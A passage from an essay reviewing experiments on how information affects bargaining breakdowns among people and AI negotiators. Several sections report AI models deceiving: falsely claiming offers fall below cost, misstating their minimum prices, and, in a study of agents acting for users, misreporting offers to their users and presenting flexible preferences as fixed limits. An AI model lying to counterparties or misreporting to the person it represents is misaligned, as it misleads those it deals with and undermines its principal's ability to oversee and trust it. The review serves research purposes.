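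The extra information helped because a second union that knew only that the payoff was zero could not tell whether the first firm had only 30 or had 100 and refused a demand it thought greedy.

Firms often refused demands they could afford. A firm with 100 could pay any demand the rules allowed, yet across all the negotiations such firms refused 17 percent of demands. Of all the strikes, 38 percent were refusals of demands that the firm could have paid. Telling the union how much the firm had would stop it from demanding 50 from a firm with 30, but would not make a firm with 100 accept a demand it considered unfair.

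### When ignorance makes an unfair offer acceptable

People can object to an unequal split only if they know, or suspect, that it is unequal. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, tested what happens when they do not know. A buyer made a single offer to a seller, who could accept or refuse it. The good was worth either 70 or 90 to the buyer and cost the seller either 10 or 30. All 374 participants knew these possibilities and their own figure, and the experimenters varied who also knew the other's. The table covers the last ten of 30 rounds:

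| Who knew both figures | Offers refused | Buyers' share of possible gains | Sellers' share of possible gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 11.8% | 49.2% | 39.0% |
| Only the seller | 11.1% | 53.8% | 35.1% |
| Only the buyer | 10.6% | 54.9% | 34.5% |
| Neither | 13.9% | 54.2% | 31.9% |

Information changed how buyers and sellers split the gains from trade far more than it changed the number of agreements. Suppose the good costs the seller 10 and the buyer offers 40. The seller would gain 30, while the buyer would gain 30 if they value the good at 70 and 50 if they value it at 90. A seller who does not know the buyer's value cannot tell how much the buyer would gain. Buyers with a value of 90 who knew the seller's cost took advantage of this, offering nearly 7 less to sellers who did not know their value than to sellers who did.

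Sellers gave buyers the benefit of the doubt, which helped keep the lower offers from leading to more refusals. They overestimated how many low offers came from buyers with a value of 70. Intentions also mattered, since a buyer who does not know the seller's cost may make an unfair offer by accident. Among sellers who did not know the buyer's value, those with a cost of 30 were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer did not know their cost.

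Sellers earned more when they knew the buyer's value, but buyers never gained from knowing the seller's cost and earned least when both sides had complete information. Given the choice, only sellers would have a reason to learn the other side's information.

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, learning the other side's prize could increase disagreement. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* found hardly any effect. In *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) found that people who were told the total sum received higher offers but were also more likely to refuse them. The net effect on disagreement depends on how much offers improve when the other side can check them, and how much less tolerant people become of the unfair offers that remain.

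The effect of information also depends on how much the two sides can gain. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2021), people bargained over several issues at once. More information about each other's values and costs made agreement more likely when the possible gains were small, but led to more risk-taking and conflicts over fairness when the gains were large. These effects offset each other, so more information did not raise people's total gains.

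The width of the settlement range may explain this. People who do not know each other's limits can easily miss a narrow range, and information helps them find it. When the range is wide, they have little trouble finding an agreement that suits both sides, so from the information each side mostly learns how well the other is doing. Being able to make a single offer covering several issues, instead of pricing each one separately, was critical for reaching agreement.

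### When information should help

The condition from the strike experiments helps explain why information made so little difference to the buyers and sellers. A seller with a cost of 10 who did not know the buyer's value knew that the possible gains were 60 or 80, with equal odds. The smaller gain was 75 percent of the larger, well above the 50 percent chance of the larger, so disagreement would have been wasteful for everyone. The same was true for a seller with a cost of 30, and for a buyer who did not know the seller's cost. Any price between 30 and 70 was also certain to suit both sides. In the Lyon experiment, however, the smaller sum was only 30 percent of the larger, below the 70 percent chance of the larger. The sum was either 100 or 30, so a union that wanted a good share of 100 had to risk a strike at a firm with 30.

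More information should therefore reduce disagreement most when the uninformed side thinks widely different sums are possible and the larger ones are likely. Bebchuk's model has a similar threshold for lawsuits. Once the remaining uncertainty is small enough that both sides prefer a safe agreement, further information may only create new grounds for complaint.

The rules of bargaining can matter as much as the information. Camerer and colleagues report that when both sides have private information, people who talk face to face or exchange written messages usually disagree less than theory predicts. When each side can make only one offer, disagreements are more common and theory predicts behaviour surprisingly well. Even then, players can capture a large portion of the gains from trade, as they did in the eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, where buyer and seller named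 prices simultaneously.

The best bargaining procedure may depend on whether the sides have private information. *The role of information in different bargaining protocols* compared free negotiation with a new mechanism designed to exploit differences in how much each side cares about each issue. Free negotiation did best when both sides knew each other's valuations, and the mechanism did best when they did not.

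### How much disagreement remains

In Sopher's experiment on the joint-cost theory, pairs bargained over a known sum of money that shrank with each period of delay. Rubinstein's result suggests they should have agreed at once, but strikes were frequent and did not disappear as the experiment went on.

Other experiments with complete information produced far fewer failures. In 1975, Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had 30 pairs of students bargain face to face, and every pair reached an agreement. Ten of the pairs divided 60 chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. They could have disagreed over whether to split the chips or the money equally, but all ten pairs split the money equally.

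Roth and Malouf later had anonymous players divide chips over computer terminals. When both players knew that a chip was worth 1 cent to one of them and 3 cents to the other, agreements varied much more than in the other conditions, and most fell between an equal split of chips and an equal split of money. Only 7 of the 184 games across all conditions ended without agreement. Information had no significant effect on the number of failures, but with so few failures the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

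In the experiments that report a failure rate, the rate with complete information ranged from zero, among the students who met face to face, to 26 percent, in the lottery games where players did not know what their opponents knew. It was 12 percent among the buyers and sellers who both knew everything. The experiments differed in their rules, stakes and time limits, so comparing their rates does not show how much any one feature matters. But the results rule out the prediction that disagreement disappears once both sides know what is at stake.

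Complete information does not guarantee early agreement either. In a 1988 study, Roth and colleagues found that the large majority of agreements came just before a known deadline. So a long wait before a deal is not good evidence that one side was hiding something.

A defender of the private-information view can answer that the players still had private information, just as a union or firm does about its own resolve. Forsythe and colleagues found large differences in how much people cared about others' payoffs and how willing they were to take risks. They concluded that experimenters cannot control what players know about each other in the way the theory requires. A player who demands 60 out of a known 100 may fail to reach a deal because they didn't know the opponent cared enough about equality to refuse.

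## How AI negotiators behave when they know more or less about each other

Like people, AI negotiators have their own habits, but an experimenter can run the same bargain many times with the same model and change only the facts in each side's instructions. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main experiments, each model negotiated with copies of itself, and every copy was told to gain as much as possible for its own side.

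There were three settings and three levels of information:

| Setting | Least | Coarse | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A buyer and a seller bargain over one item | Own value or cost | Also that some price would benefit both | Also the other side's exact value or cost |
| Three buyers and three sellers each name one price | Own value or cost | Also the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | Also everyone's exact values and costs |
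| Two traders swap goods | Own value for each good | Also which good the other values more | Also the other's exact values |

Most of the reported comparisons are between coarse and full information. In the first setting, both sides already know from the coarse information that a settlement range exists, so these comparisons show the effect of adding exact figures.

### More agreements, but less equal ones

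When bargaining over one item, the buyer and seller take turns for two, four or six messages, and the last message can only accept or reject. Both know that values and costs can be anything from 20 to 100.

When AI negotiators know the least about each other, talks can fail much as they do in private-information models. In one negotiation, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4, and GPT-5.1 valued the item at 26.6. GPT-5.1 offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all three offers, falsely saying they were below its cost, and the two sides missed a joint gain of 4.2.

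Exact figures prevented some failures even when both sides already knew that a deal was possible:

| Model and message limit | Agreements, coarse | Agreements, full | Equality of agreements, coarse | Equality of agreements, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, four messages | 70% | 93.3% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.17 |

The equality score is four times the buyer's share of the gains multiplied by the seller's share. It is 1 for an equal split and 0 if one side takes everything. If all of GPT-5.1's agreements split the gains the same way, a score of 0.84 would mean a 70–30 split and 0.24 roughly 94–6.

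A lopsided agreement divides the gains unequally but wastes none of them. Erdogan and colleagues' overall score barely reflects this, because a breakdown scores zero and a very unequal agreement scores almost zero. Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 with full information, even though all of its negotiations now ended in agreement.

The agreements became so unequal because the side that moved first could demand nearly everything and get it. With a limit of two messages, one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. When GPT-5.1 had full information, sellers got 97.3 percent of the gains in completed deals if they moved first and 0.4 percent if the buyer did. People often refuse offers that leave them so little. If the other side will accept almost any offer within its limit, a negotiator that knows that limit can safely make an offer right at it, while one that has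 to guess may ask for too much and lose the deal.

Allowing more messages made the division more equal for several models. With full information, Claude Opus 5.5's equality score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 did not follow this pattern. Even with six messages, its sellers took 98.7 percent when they moved first and 17.4 percent when they moved second.

Full information also made GPT-5.1 more likely to bargain up to the deadline. When the limit was six messages, the fifth was the last chance to make an offer. GPT-5.1 made one then in 17 of 30 negotiations with full information and 5 of 30 with coarse information. In 13 of those 17, it demanded more than it had in its previous offer.

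Full information generally helped more when there was less to gain. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another. When the possible gains were 15 or less, full information raised the overall scores of all six pairings, by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the possible gains were above 35, the change ranged from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 9. Bochet and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. If the extra agreements come mainly from narrow settlement ranges, each one saves little value.

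These experiments were small, with 30 negotiations per model in each condition, based on 15 pairs of values and costs. GPT-5.1's improvement from 70 to 93.3 percent is therefore a difference of seven negotiations. The margins of error do not account for how much a model's answers vary when it is asked again. A deal was possible for every pair, so the experiments did not test whether the models would walk away when they should.

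Some of the failures were mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information, 5 of 90 with coarse information and none with full information. In most of these cases, it had written in its reasoning that it should reject the price. The software blocked the deals, and both sides got nothing. Full information may have prevented some breakdowns by making such errors less likely, rather than by resolving doubt about the other side's limit.

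### One price each and no second chance

Full information had the opposite effect in the auctions, where each buyer and seller names a single price without seeing anyone else's. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

| Model | Share of possible gains achieved, coarse | Share of possible gains achieved, full |
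| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The gains fell for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. With full information, sellers asked for more in every model, and buyers offered less in all but Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and it costs the seller 20. If they know only the rankings, the buyer might cautiously bid 65 and the seller ask for 35, and they trade at 50. Once they see the exact figures, each can see a gain of 60 and try to get most of it. If the buyer bids 40 and the seller asks for 60, they don't trade and the gain is lost. Any price from 20 to 80 would work if both named it, but they can't tell from the figures which one to name.

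With full information, trades failed over price, not because the models misjudged who should trade with whom. The pairs that the auction formed could still have produced more than 99 percent of the possible gains if their prices had met. The losses were greatest where there were the largest gains to divide. In markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade was worth 35 to 50, nine models completed fewer trades with full information than without it, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the same number. Where that trade was worth only 2 to 8, several models completed more with full information. These failures are much more consistent with informed parties fighting over how to divide the gains than with private information.

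### When negotiators can try again

A bad first price matters much less if the two sides can revise it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, used a similar rule but gave one buyer and one seller up to six rounds and let them exchange messages. Five models each played 80 negotiations at every level of information:

| Model | Deals, both know both limits | Deals, neither knows the other's | Rounds, both know | Rounds, neither knows |
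| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 3.75 | 4.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 4.61 | 4.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.8% | 100% | 3.77 | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 4.64 | 4.59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.8% | 100% | 2.84 | 2.29 |

Hardly any negotiations failed, whatever the two sides knew about each other. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's lowest acceptable price was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest was between $2.10 and $3.00. One reason for the high rate of agreement is that both sides knew these ranges, so they could be certain that $2.10 was acceptable to both.

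When only one side knew both limits, the side that knew less usually got the larger share, the reverse of what theory predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got about 70 percent of the gains as a buyer that did not know the seller's limit. In about two-thirds of negotiations, the uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other side's limit, while the informed side opened more softly and conceded more. If informed negotiators give way instead of holding out, private information will cause few breakdowns.

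### Agreements that come late

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied private information closer to that in the strike models. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether to expect sales of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and they get nothing if they never agree.

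The study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the core set of 2,160, in which each model faced a copy of itself, 98.9 percent ended in agreement. The two sides got 95.4 percent of the possible gains, not counting the cost of delay. Only about a quarter of the shortfall came from failed negotiations, and most of the rest from agreeing on the wrong quantity or payment.

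But agreement took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for fully rational bargainers. If a fully rational buyer moves first, its offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. A low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round two.

The rules help explain why the loss appears as delay instead of failure to agree. After a refusal, both sides can still gain from another offer, and neither has a better alternative to continuing. In the one-shot auction, incompatible demands end in a lost trade, while ten rounds give negotiators time to reconcile them.

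Liang and Xu also point to the sellers' opening offers. Sellers proposed 60.5 units on average, which is about right for an average buyer but wrong for either actual kind, instead of making an offer designed to separate the two. The buyer then had to make a counteroffer. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because negotiations took just as long when the buyer moved first. High-demand buyers opened by asking for about 78 units and low-demand buyers for about 42, which strongly suggested their demand, yet the two sides still needed nearly three rounds to agree.

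The experiment also had no comparison group in which the seller knew the buyer's demand, so it cannot show how much of the delay private information caused. Results from Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that it may not have caused much. Their models took three to five rounds in most conditions even when both sides knew everything, and removing the private information shortened bargaining by at most about half a round.

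The loss from delay depends on how quickly profits are assumed to shrink. The instructions specified how much each side's profit would fall with every round, from 10 percent in some negotiations to as much as 60 percent in others. At 10 percent, a side that agrees in round three instead of round one loses 19 percent of its profit. Across all conditions, the models kept 66 percent of the possible gains after allowing for delay, compared with 96 percent in the benchmark. But a round between two AI systems takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses.

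The models took an average of 3.39 rounds when told the cost of delay and 4.02 when it wasn't mentioned, with no clear change in the gains before allowing for delay. More capable models also took longer. The flagship models averaged 3.25 rounds and got 98.9 percent of the gains before allowing for delay, while the weakest group averaged 2.75 rounds and got 91.0 percent. A firm that loses money every day without a contract might therefore do worse with a more capable model, unless it limits the number of rounds.

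### When there may be nothing to agree on

In these experiments, a deal was always possible. But in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models from 2025 bargained over the prices of used and new goods for up to ten rounds without knowing the other side's limit or whether any price would suit both. No such price existed in a third of the 15,000 negotiations.

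When a deal was possible, the share of negotiations that reached one ranged from 86.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer to 98.0 percent with o3. These negotiations come closer to the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, so better negotiators might still have missed some of the possible deals.

A high rate of agreement is not always good, because a negotiator can avoid breakdowns by accepting deals that leave its owner worse off than no deal would. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 as a seller still agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5 percent of its negotiations with o3.

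A model could bargain hard and still complete many deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own limit, compared with about twice for the other models, and then conceded quickly. It got the largest share of the gains and completed the most deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, got the smallest share and completed the fewest deals.

Training changed the rate of agreement far more than information did in most of these experiments. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to imitate transcripts of another model's negotiations. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, in negotiations with GPT-4.1. The table shows the larger model's results as a seller facing GPT-4.1, when a deal was possible:

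| Stage of training | Deals completed | Seller's share of the gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | More than half |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% |

The seller had the same kind of information at every stage. Imitation training made it hold out for better terms, and half of the worthwhile deals failed. Reinforcement learning then reversed this, because walking away and accepting a loss-making deal both scored zero for the outcome, so the model risked little by agreeing. As a buyer, however, the smaller model completed more deals after imitation training, probably because it had negotiated so badly before.

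The wording of the instructions can matter too. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for negotiators that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. In more than 120,000 negotiations, negotiators with warmer instructions reached agreement more often but got less from each deal. This is consistent with the poor results of the buyer that conceded fastest, because a negotiator can be friendly without giving way on price.

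Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found no clear effect of aggressive instructions on whether items sold. In that experiment, Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees and struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items. Many of the unsold items may have had no interested buyer, so they are not evidence of bargaining breakdowns.

Counting agreements can also miss a loss. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a seller with a limited number of messages faces several buyers whose budgets it does not know. Leading models playing the seller tended to concentrate on whoever made a high early bid, so they made a deal but often missed buyers who could have paid more.

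### Effects that depend on the model

The swapping experiment in *Who Should Know What?* shows most clearly that the same information can help one model and hurt another. Suppose trader A has three apples and one pear, and trader B has one apple and three pears. An apple is worth 10 to A and 60 to B, while a pear is worth 90 to A and 40 to B. If they swap three apples for three pears, A gains 240 and B gains 60, so the total gain is 300.

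If B knows A's exact values, it can see that A would still gain by giving three apples for one pear. That trade gives B 140 and A 60, so B more than doubles its gain while the total falls to 200. If B knows only that A prefers pears, it cannot tell whether A would accept that trade.

| Model | Share of possible gains achieved, coarse | Share of possible gains achieved, full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
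| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The two models that did worse with full information were already close to the maximum when they knew only which good the other side preferred. Knowing the exact values could hardly help them find a better trade, but it could help each side demand more. The two that did better had been missing good trades. When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of goods from two to ten, good trades became harder to find, and full information helped nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with full information when there were two goods, rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent with ten. Full information may therefore affect models differently partly because the task is harder for some than for others.

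Talking can make up for some of the missing information. In a smaller set of these markets, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's results by 30.6 percentage points with the least information, but by only 2.8 points with full information.

The harm from full information in the auctions was more consistent. When two different models played the buyers and the sellers, full information lowered total gains by 5 to 15 percentage points in all six combinations. Gemini 3.7 Flash had done better with full information when it played both sides, but did worse with it in every combination with another model. Testing a negotiator only against copies of itself can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether to share information.

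### A mediator that knows both sides' values

Information that leads negotiators to demand too much may still be useful to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 of the two-good markets. A third copy of the model acted as the mediator and was told to maximise the traders' total gains. It proposed one trade, which went ahead only if both traders privately accepted it.

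With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum. When the traders negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models did better with coarse information than with full information. With the least information or coarse information, direct negotiation did better than the mediator, because the traders could learn from each other's messages while the mediator had to make a single proposal using only the information it had.

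The comparison changed several things at once. The mediator's goal and information both differed from the traders', and there was no haggling after its proposal. The experimenters also told the mediator the traders' true values. In practice, it would have to ask the traders, who could gain by lying, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

People may be willing to tell an AI mediator things they would not tell each other. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a fictional web domain. In some pairs, a language model interviewed each side in confidence after they had agreed on a deal, then proposed improvements. Its proposals rarely changed the price, but they added other terms that people almost never included on their own. Because the model stepped in only after an agreement, the experiment shows that confidential information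 can improve a deal, but not that it can prevent a breakdown.

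## Whether AI negotiators meet the conditions behind the human finding

Better information has prevented some bargaining breakdowns between people, but far from all. We can expect the same for AI negotiators only if their breakdowns come from missing information and the stakes and setting are similar enough to those of strikes and lawsuits. The information must also reach whoever makes the decision, and someone must be able to prove it or hold it safely. The negotiators must believe it, and both sides must interpret it the same way.

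### Missing information or a contest over shares

When AI negotiators could exchange several offers over one item, exact figures helped some of them reach more agreements, especially when there was little to gain from a deal. In one-shot auctions, the same kind of information led them to demand more and lose trades. So some of their breakdowns are caused by missing information and others by each side trying to get a larger share.

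Training for profit could make the contest worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning to earn as much as it could as both buyer and seller. When only one side knew both limits, training reduced the share of negotiations ending in a deal by up to 14 percentage points. Both sides had the same information as before training, so the extra breakdowns came from harder demands. Telling the less informed side the other's limit might still have prevented some of them.

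Owners also have a reason to make their negotiators bargain harder. In the experiments by Liang and Xu, the cost of delay stated in the instructions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design could explain. An owner can understate this cost in its instructions, but if both owners do so, neither gains an advantage and the talks may last longer.

The case that private information causes breakdowns is therefore strongest where the settlement range is narrow and negotiators can revise their offers. It would be much stronger if an experiment with hard bargainers and large gains from agreement found that revealing both sides' limits reduced the value lost to breakdowns.

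### Whether negotiators believe each other

A seller's claim about its costs can prevent a breakdown only if the buyer believes it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their negotiation transcripts and both sides' true limits, and had it rate honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant outright lies, 1 misleading but technically true claims, 2 withholding information without lying, and 4 full helpfulness even against one's own interest. For credulity, 0 meant ignoring the other side's claims, 2 evaluating them critically, and 4 trusting them completely.

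When one side knew both limits, its honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in all five models, and the other side's credulity averaged between 2.2 and 2.7. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have gained from any price above $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. In another, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one.

The exact scores depend on which model is the judge. A second model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order but classified statements as outright lies more often. The only human check covered 20 negotiations, and one of the researchers did the rating.

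The misleading claims did not help the informed side, which usually got the smaller share. Messages mattered less than offers. When negotiators could exchange only offers, GPT-5.2's uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage, while its uninformed sellers kept most of theirs.

Trusting the other side is also different from being able to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose half of all sellers have a cost of 20 and half have a cost of 60, but all of them claim 60. A buyer who values the item at 80 and believes every seller might pay 70 each time, which avoids breakdowns but means overpaying the sellers whose cost is 20. If the same buyer believed no one, they might offer 40 and fail to trade with the sellers whose cost is 60.

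When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for profit, and only as a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.7 points. In one version, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. An owner who had lost money this way might tell its negotiator to disbelieve every claim, and then true claims would not persuade it either. The trained model was small and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may respond differently.

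These results are a reason not to rely on what AI negotiators tell each other. A better test would mix true and false claims at random. If negotiators accepted mostly the true ones and had fewer breakdowns as a result, unverified claims would be more useful than they now appear.

### Someone who can verify or hold the facts

If claims are unreliable, a third party could check the facts or keep them confidential. An information fiduciary is an intermediary that may not use information from one side against that side. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, GPT-4.1 took this role. It interviewed people after they had agreed on a deal and proposed changes, which took effect only if both sides accepted them.

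Both people accepted the deal in 65 of 75 pairs. Satisfaction with the deal averaged 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 among people who had no interview, though the extra attention may explain some of the difference.

People can safely reveal more after they have agreed on a price. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain will hide the deadline during price negotiations, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have fixed the price, the buyer loses nothing by mentioning the deadline. In an auction experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang, suppliers knew that the buyer's preferred project location was also the cheapest for the suppliers. They recommended that location 94 percent of the time after winning the contract but only 42 percent before.

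However, disclosing the facts can prevent a breakdown only if it happens before the two sides agree, when they have the most reason to hide them. The fiduciary also could not check whether what people told it was true.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes how computer programs might reveal facts earlier. Its main example is a dispute over territory between two countries, here called A and B. Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war would reduce each side's payoff by 10, and B would win 70 percent of the time if its army is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. Only B knows how strong its army is, and A thinks strong and weak are equally likely.

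A makes one offer. A strong B will accept no less than 60 and a weak B no less than 20. If A offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak and gets an average of 20 from a war when B is strong. B is equally likely to be strong or weak, so offering 20 gives A an average of 50. A therefore offers 20, and they go to war whenever B is strong.

B could prove its strength by inviting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that A could attack. Suppose B would lose 15 in such an attack. Once A knew that B was strong, it would offer only 60, leaving B with 45 after the attack. B expects 60 from a war, so it refuses the inspection.

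DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that reveals facts only to another program that has committed to using them as agreed. For example, B's program could reveal the strength of B's army only if A's program commits A to offering a strong B 70 and not exploiting the army's weak point. A strong B would then get 70 instead of 60, and A would get 30 instead of 20.

Each program has to predict what the other will do while the other is predicting it, which could go on forever. To stop this, both programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, using a shared random signal to do so together. Otherwise, each cooperates only if it finds that the other would. If the probability is 1 percent, a program that cheats can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

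DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could get if the others punished it. This includes the fully efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out when traders can lie about their values. But the proof relies on strong assumptions:

- both sides start with the same beliefs about which facts are likely;
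- they can prove facts to each other and cannot fake the proof;
- they can inspect each other's programs and be sure that those programs really control what each side does;
- their commitments are binding.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the necessary transparency and ability to commit. Reading a program could also expose the secrets inside it. They suggest, for example, putting copies of both systems in a sealed box, where the copies can inspect each other but report only what each program has agreed to reveal. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that different systems' commitments may be incompatible.

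The theorem also allows many different divisions, including wasteful ones. If A's program offers a strong B at most 62 and B's program accepts no less than 75, the two sides will not reach a deal even if B proves its strength, although any payment from 60 to 80 would leave both better off than war.

This condition is easiest to meet when an auditor can certify the relevant fact without revealing anything else. It is harder to meet when the fact could be used against the party that discloses it. The most useful evidence would be a trial in which systems from rival developers proved such facts to each other before agreeing on terms, and then had fewer breakdowns.

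### Whether both sides interpret the facts alike

Two copies of one model that read the same file under the same instructions should make similar forecasts. If both make the same mistake, it only shifts the settlement range. But if only one copy has seen the defendant's memo, it has private information that using the same model does not remove.

In practice, the two copies would have different instructions because each represents a different side. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested how taking a side affects forecasts. Ten models debated policy questions over three rounds and stated their own chance of winning after each speech. In the table, the gap is the amount by which the two sides' average forecasts add up to more than 100 percent:

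| Debaters | Own chance of winning, first round | Own chance, last round | Gap, first round | Gap, last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different models | 73% | 83% | 46 points | 67 points |
| Copies of one model | 64% | 75% | 28 points | 50 points |
| Copies that saw each other's forecasts | 64% | 74% | 27 points | 48 points |
| Copies told that the odds were even | 50% | 57% | 0 points | 14 points |

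In the earlier lawsuit example, the case goes to trial if the two sides' forecasts differ by more than 20 points. Copies of the same model started with a wider gap than that, and it grew as they read each other's arguments. Seeing each other's forecasts hardly helped, although the rational litigants described by Daughety and Reinganum would have revised theirs. Telling the models that the odds were even kept the average gap below 20 points throughout.

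Debates differ from lawsuits, and the models lost nothing by being overconfident. People are also overconfident in debates. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 percent on average. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some were much less biased than others. Copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, started with an estimate of 56 percent.

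Evidence from legal texts suggests a smaller effect. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) compared summaries that models wrote in different roles, such as judge or lawyer. When writing as a defence lawyer in criminal cases, GPT-4o included favourable facts at a rate about 1 percentage point higher than unfavourable ones, and DeepSeek at a rate about 4 points higher. The pattern was weaker in private law. Summaries written without an assigned role often favoured the same party even more, so the role cannot explain all of the slant.

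AI agents may also be less self-serving than people in some settings. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs made risky decisions together and then divided the credit for successes and the blame for failures. People tended to take more credit than blame. Agents based on Llama 3.3 did so less, but they chose the middle of the scale 74 percent of the time, which may reflect habit rather than fairness.

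Researchers could learn more by repeating, with current models, the experiment that varied whether students learned their side before or after reading the case file. If the timing made no difference to the models' forecasts, divergent estimates would be a minor problem for AI negotiators. If it did, the researchers could test whether a forecast from a fresh copy of the model, assigned to neither side, brought the two negotiators' forecasts closer together.

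### Whether information reaches whoever decides

In the Mexican labour court, a forecast made little difference when only the lawyers saw it. An AI negotiator could block information in the same way, depending on its role. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes three roles: an advisor makes suggestions that a person can veto, a coach comments on the person's own proposals, and a delegate acts alone. The facts must reach the AI system if it is a delegate, and the person if it is an advisor or coach.

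Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In half of them, the agents received written preferences and decided alone. In the others, one agent had to ask a user for their preferences and get the user's approval for the final deal. GPT-5.6 Terra played the users, who could not see the talks with the other side.

Agents misreported the talks to their users in 13 percent of these negotiations, for example by giving the wrong figure for an offer. In 17 percent, they presented flexible preferences to the other side as fixed limits, compared with 3 percent when there was no user. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable.

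Errors like these could cause breakdowns, but users' payoffs were still 13.7 percent higher on average. The problem varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in some way in 50 percent of negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in only 1.6 percent. Terra may have benefited from dealing with a user that ran on the same model.

An AI agent that negotiates for someone depends on the instructions it starts with. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, people wrote instructions for AI agents that bought and sold a used car. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between would benefit both. Everyone had the same goal, to gain as much as possible, and could test their instructions as often as they liked.

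Results still varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. According to Imas and colleagues, the text of the instructions explained 63 percent of the variation, and the personal characteristics of the people who wrote them explained about 17 percent. Many outcomes were an even split, and many others were zero, the amount each side received if they failed to agree.

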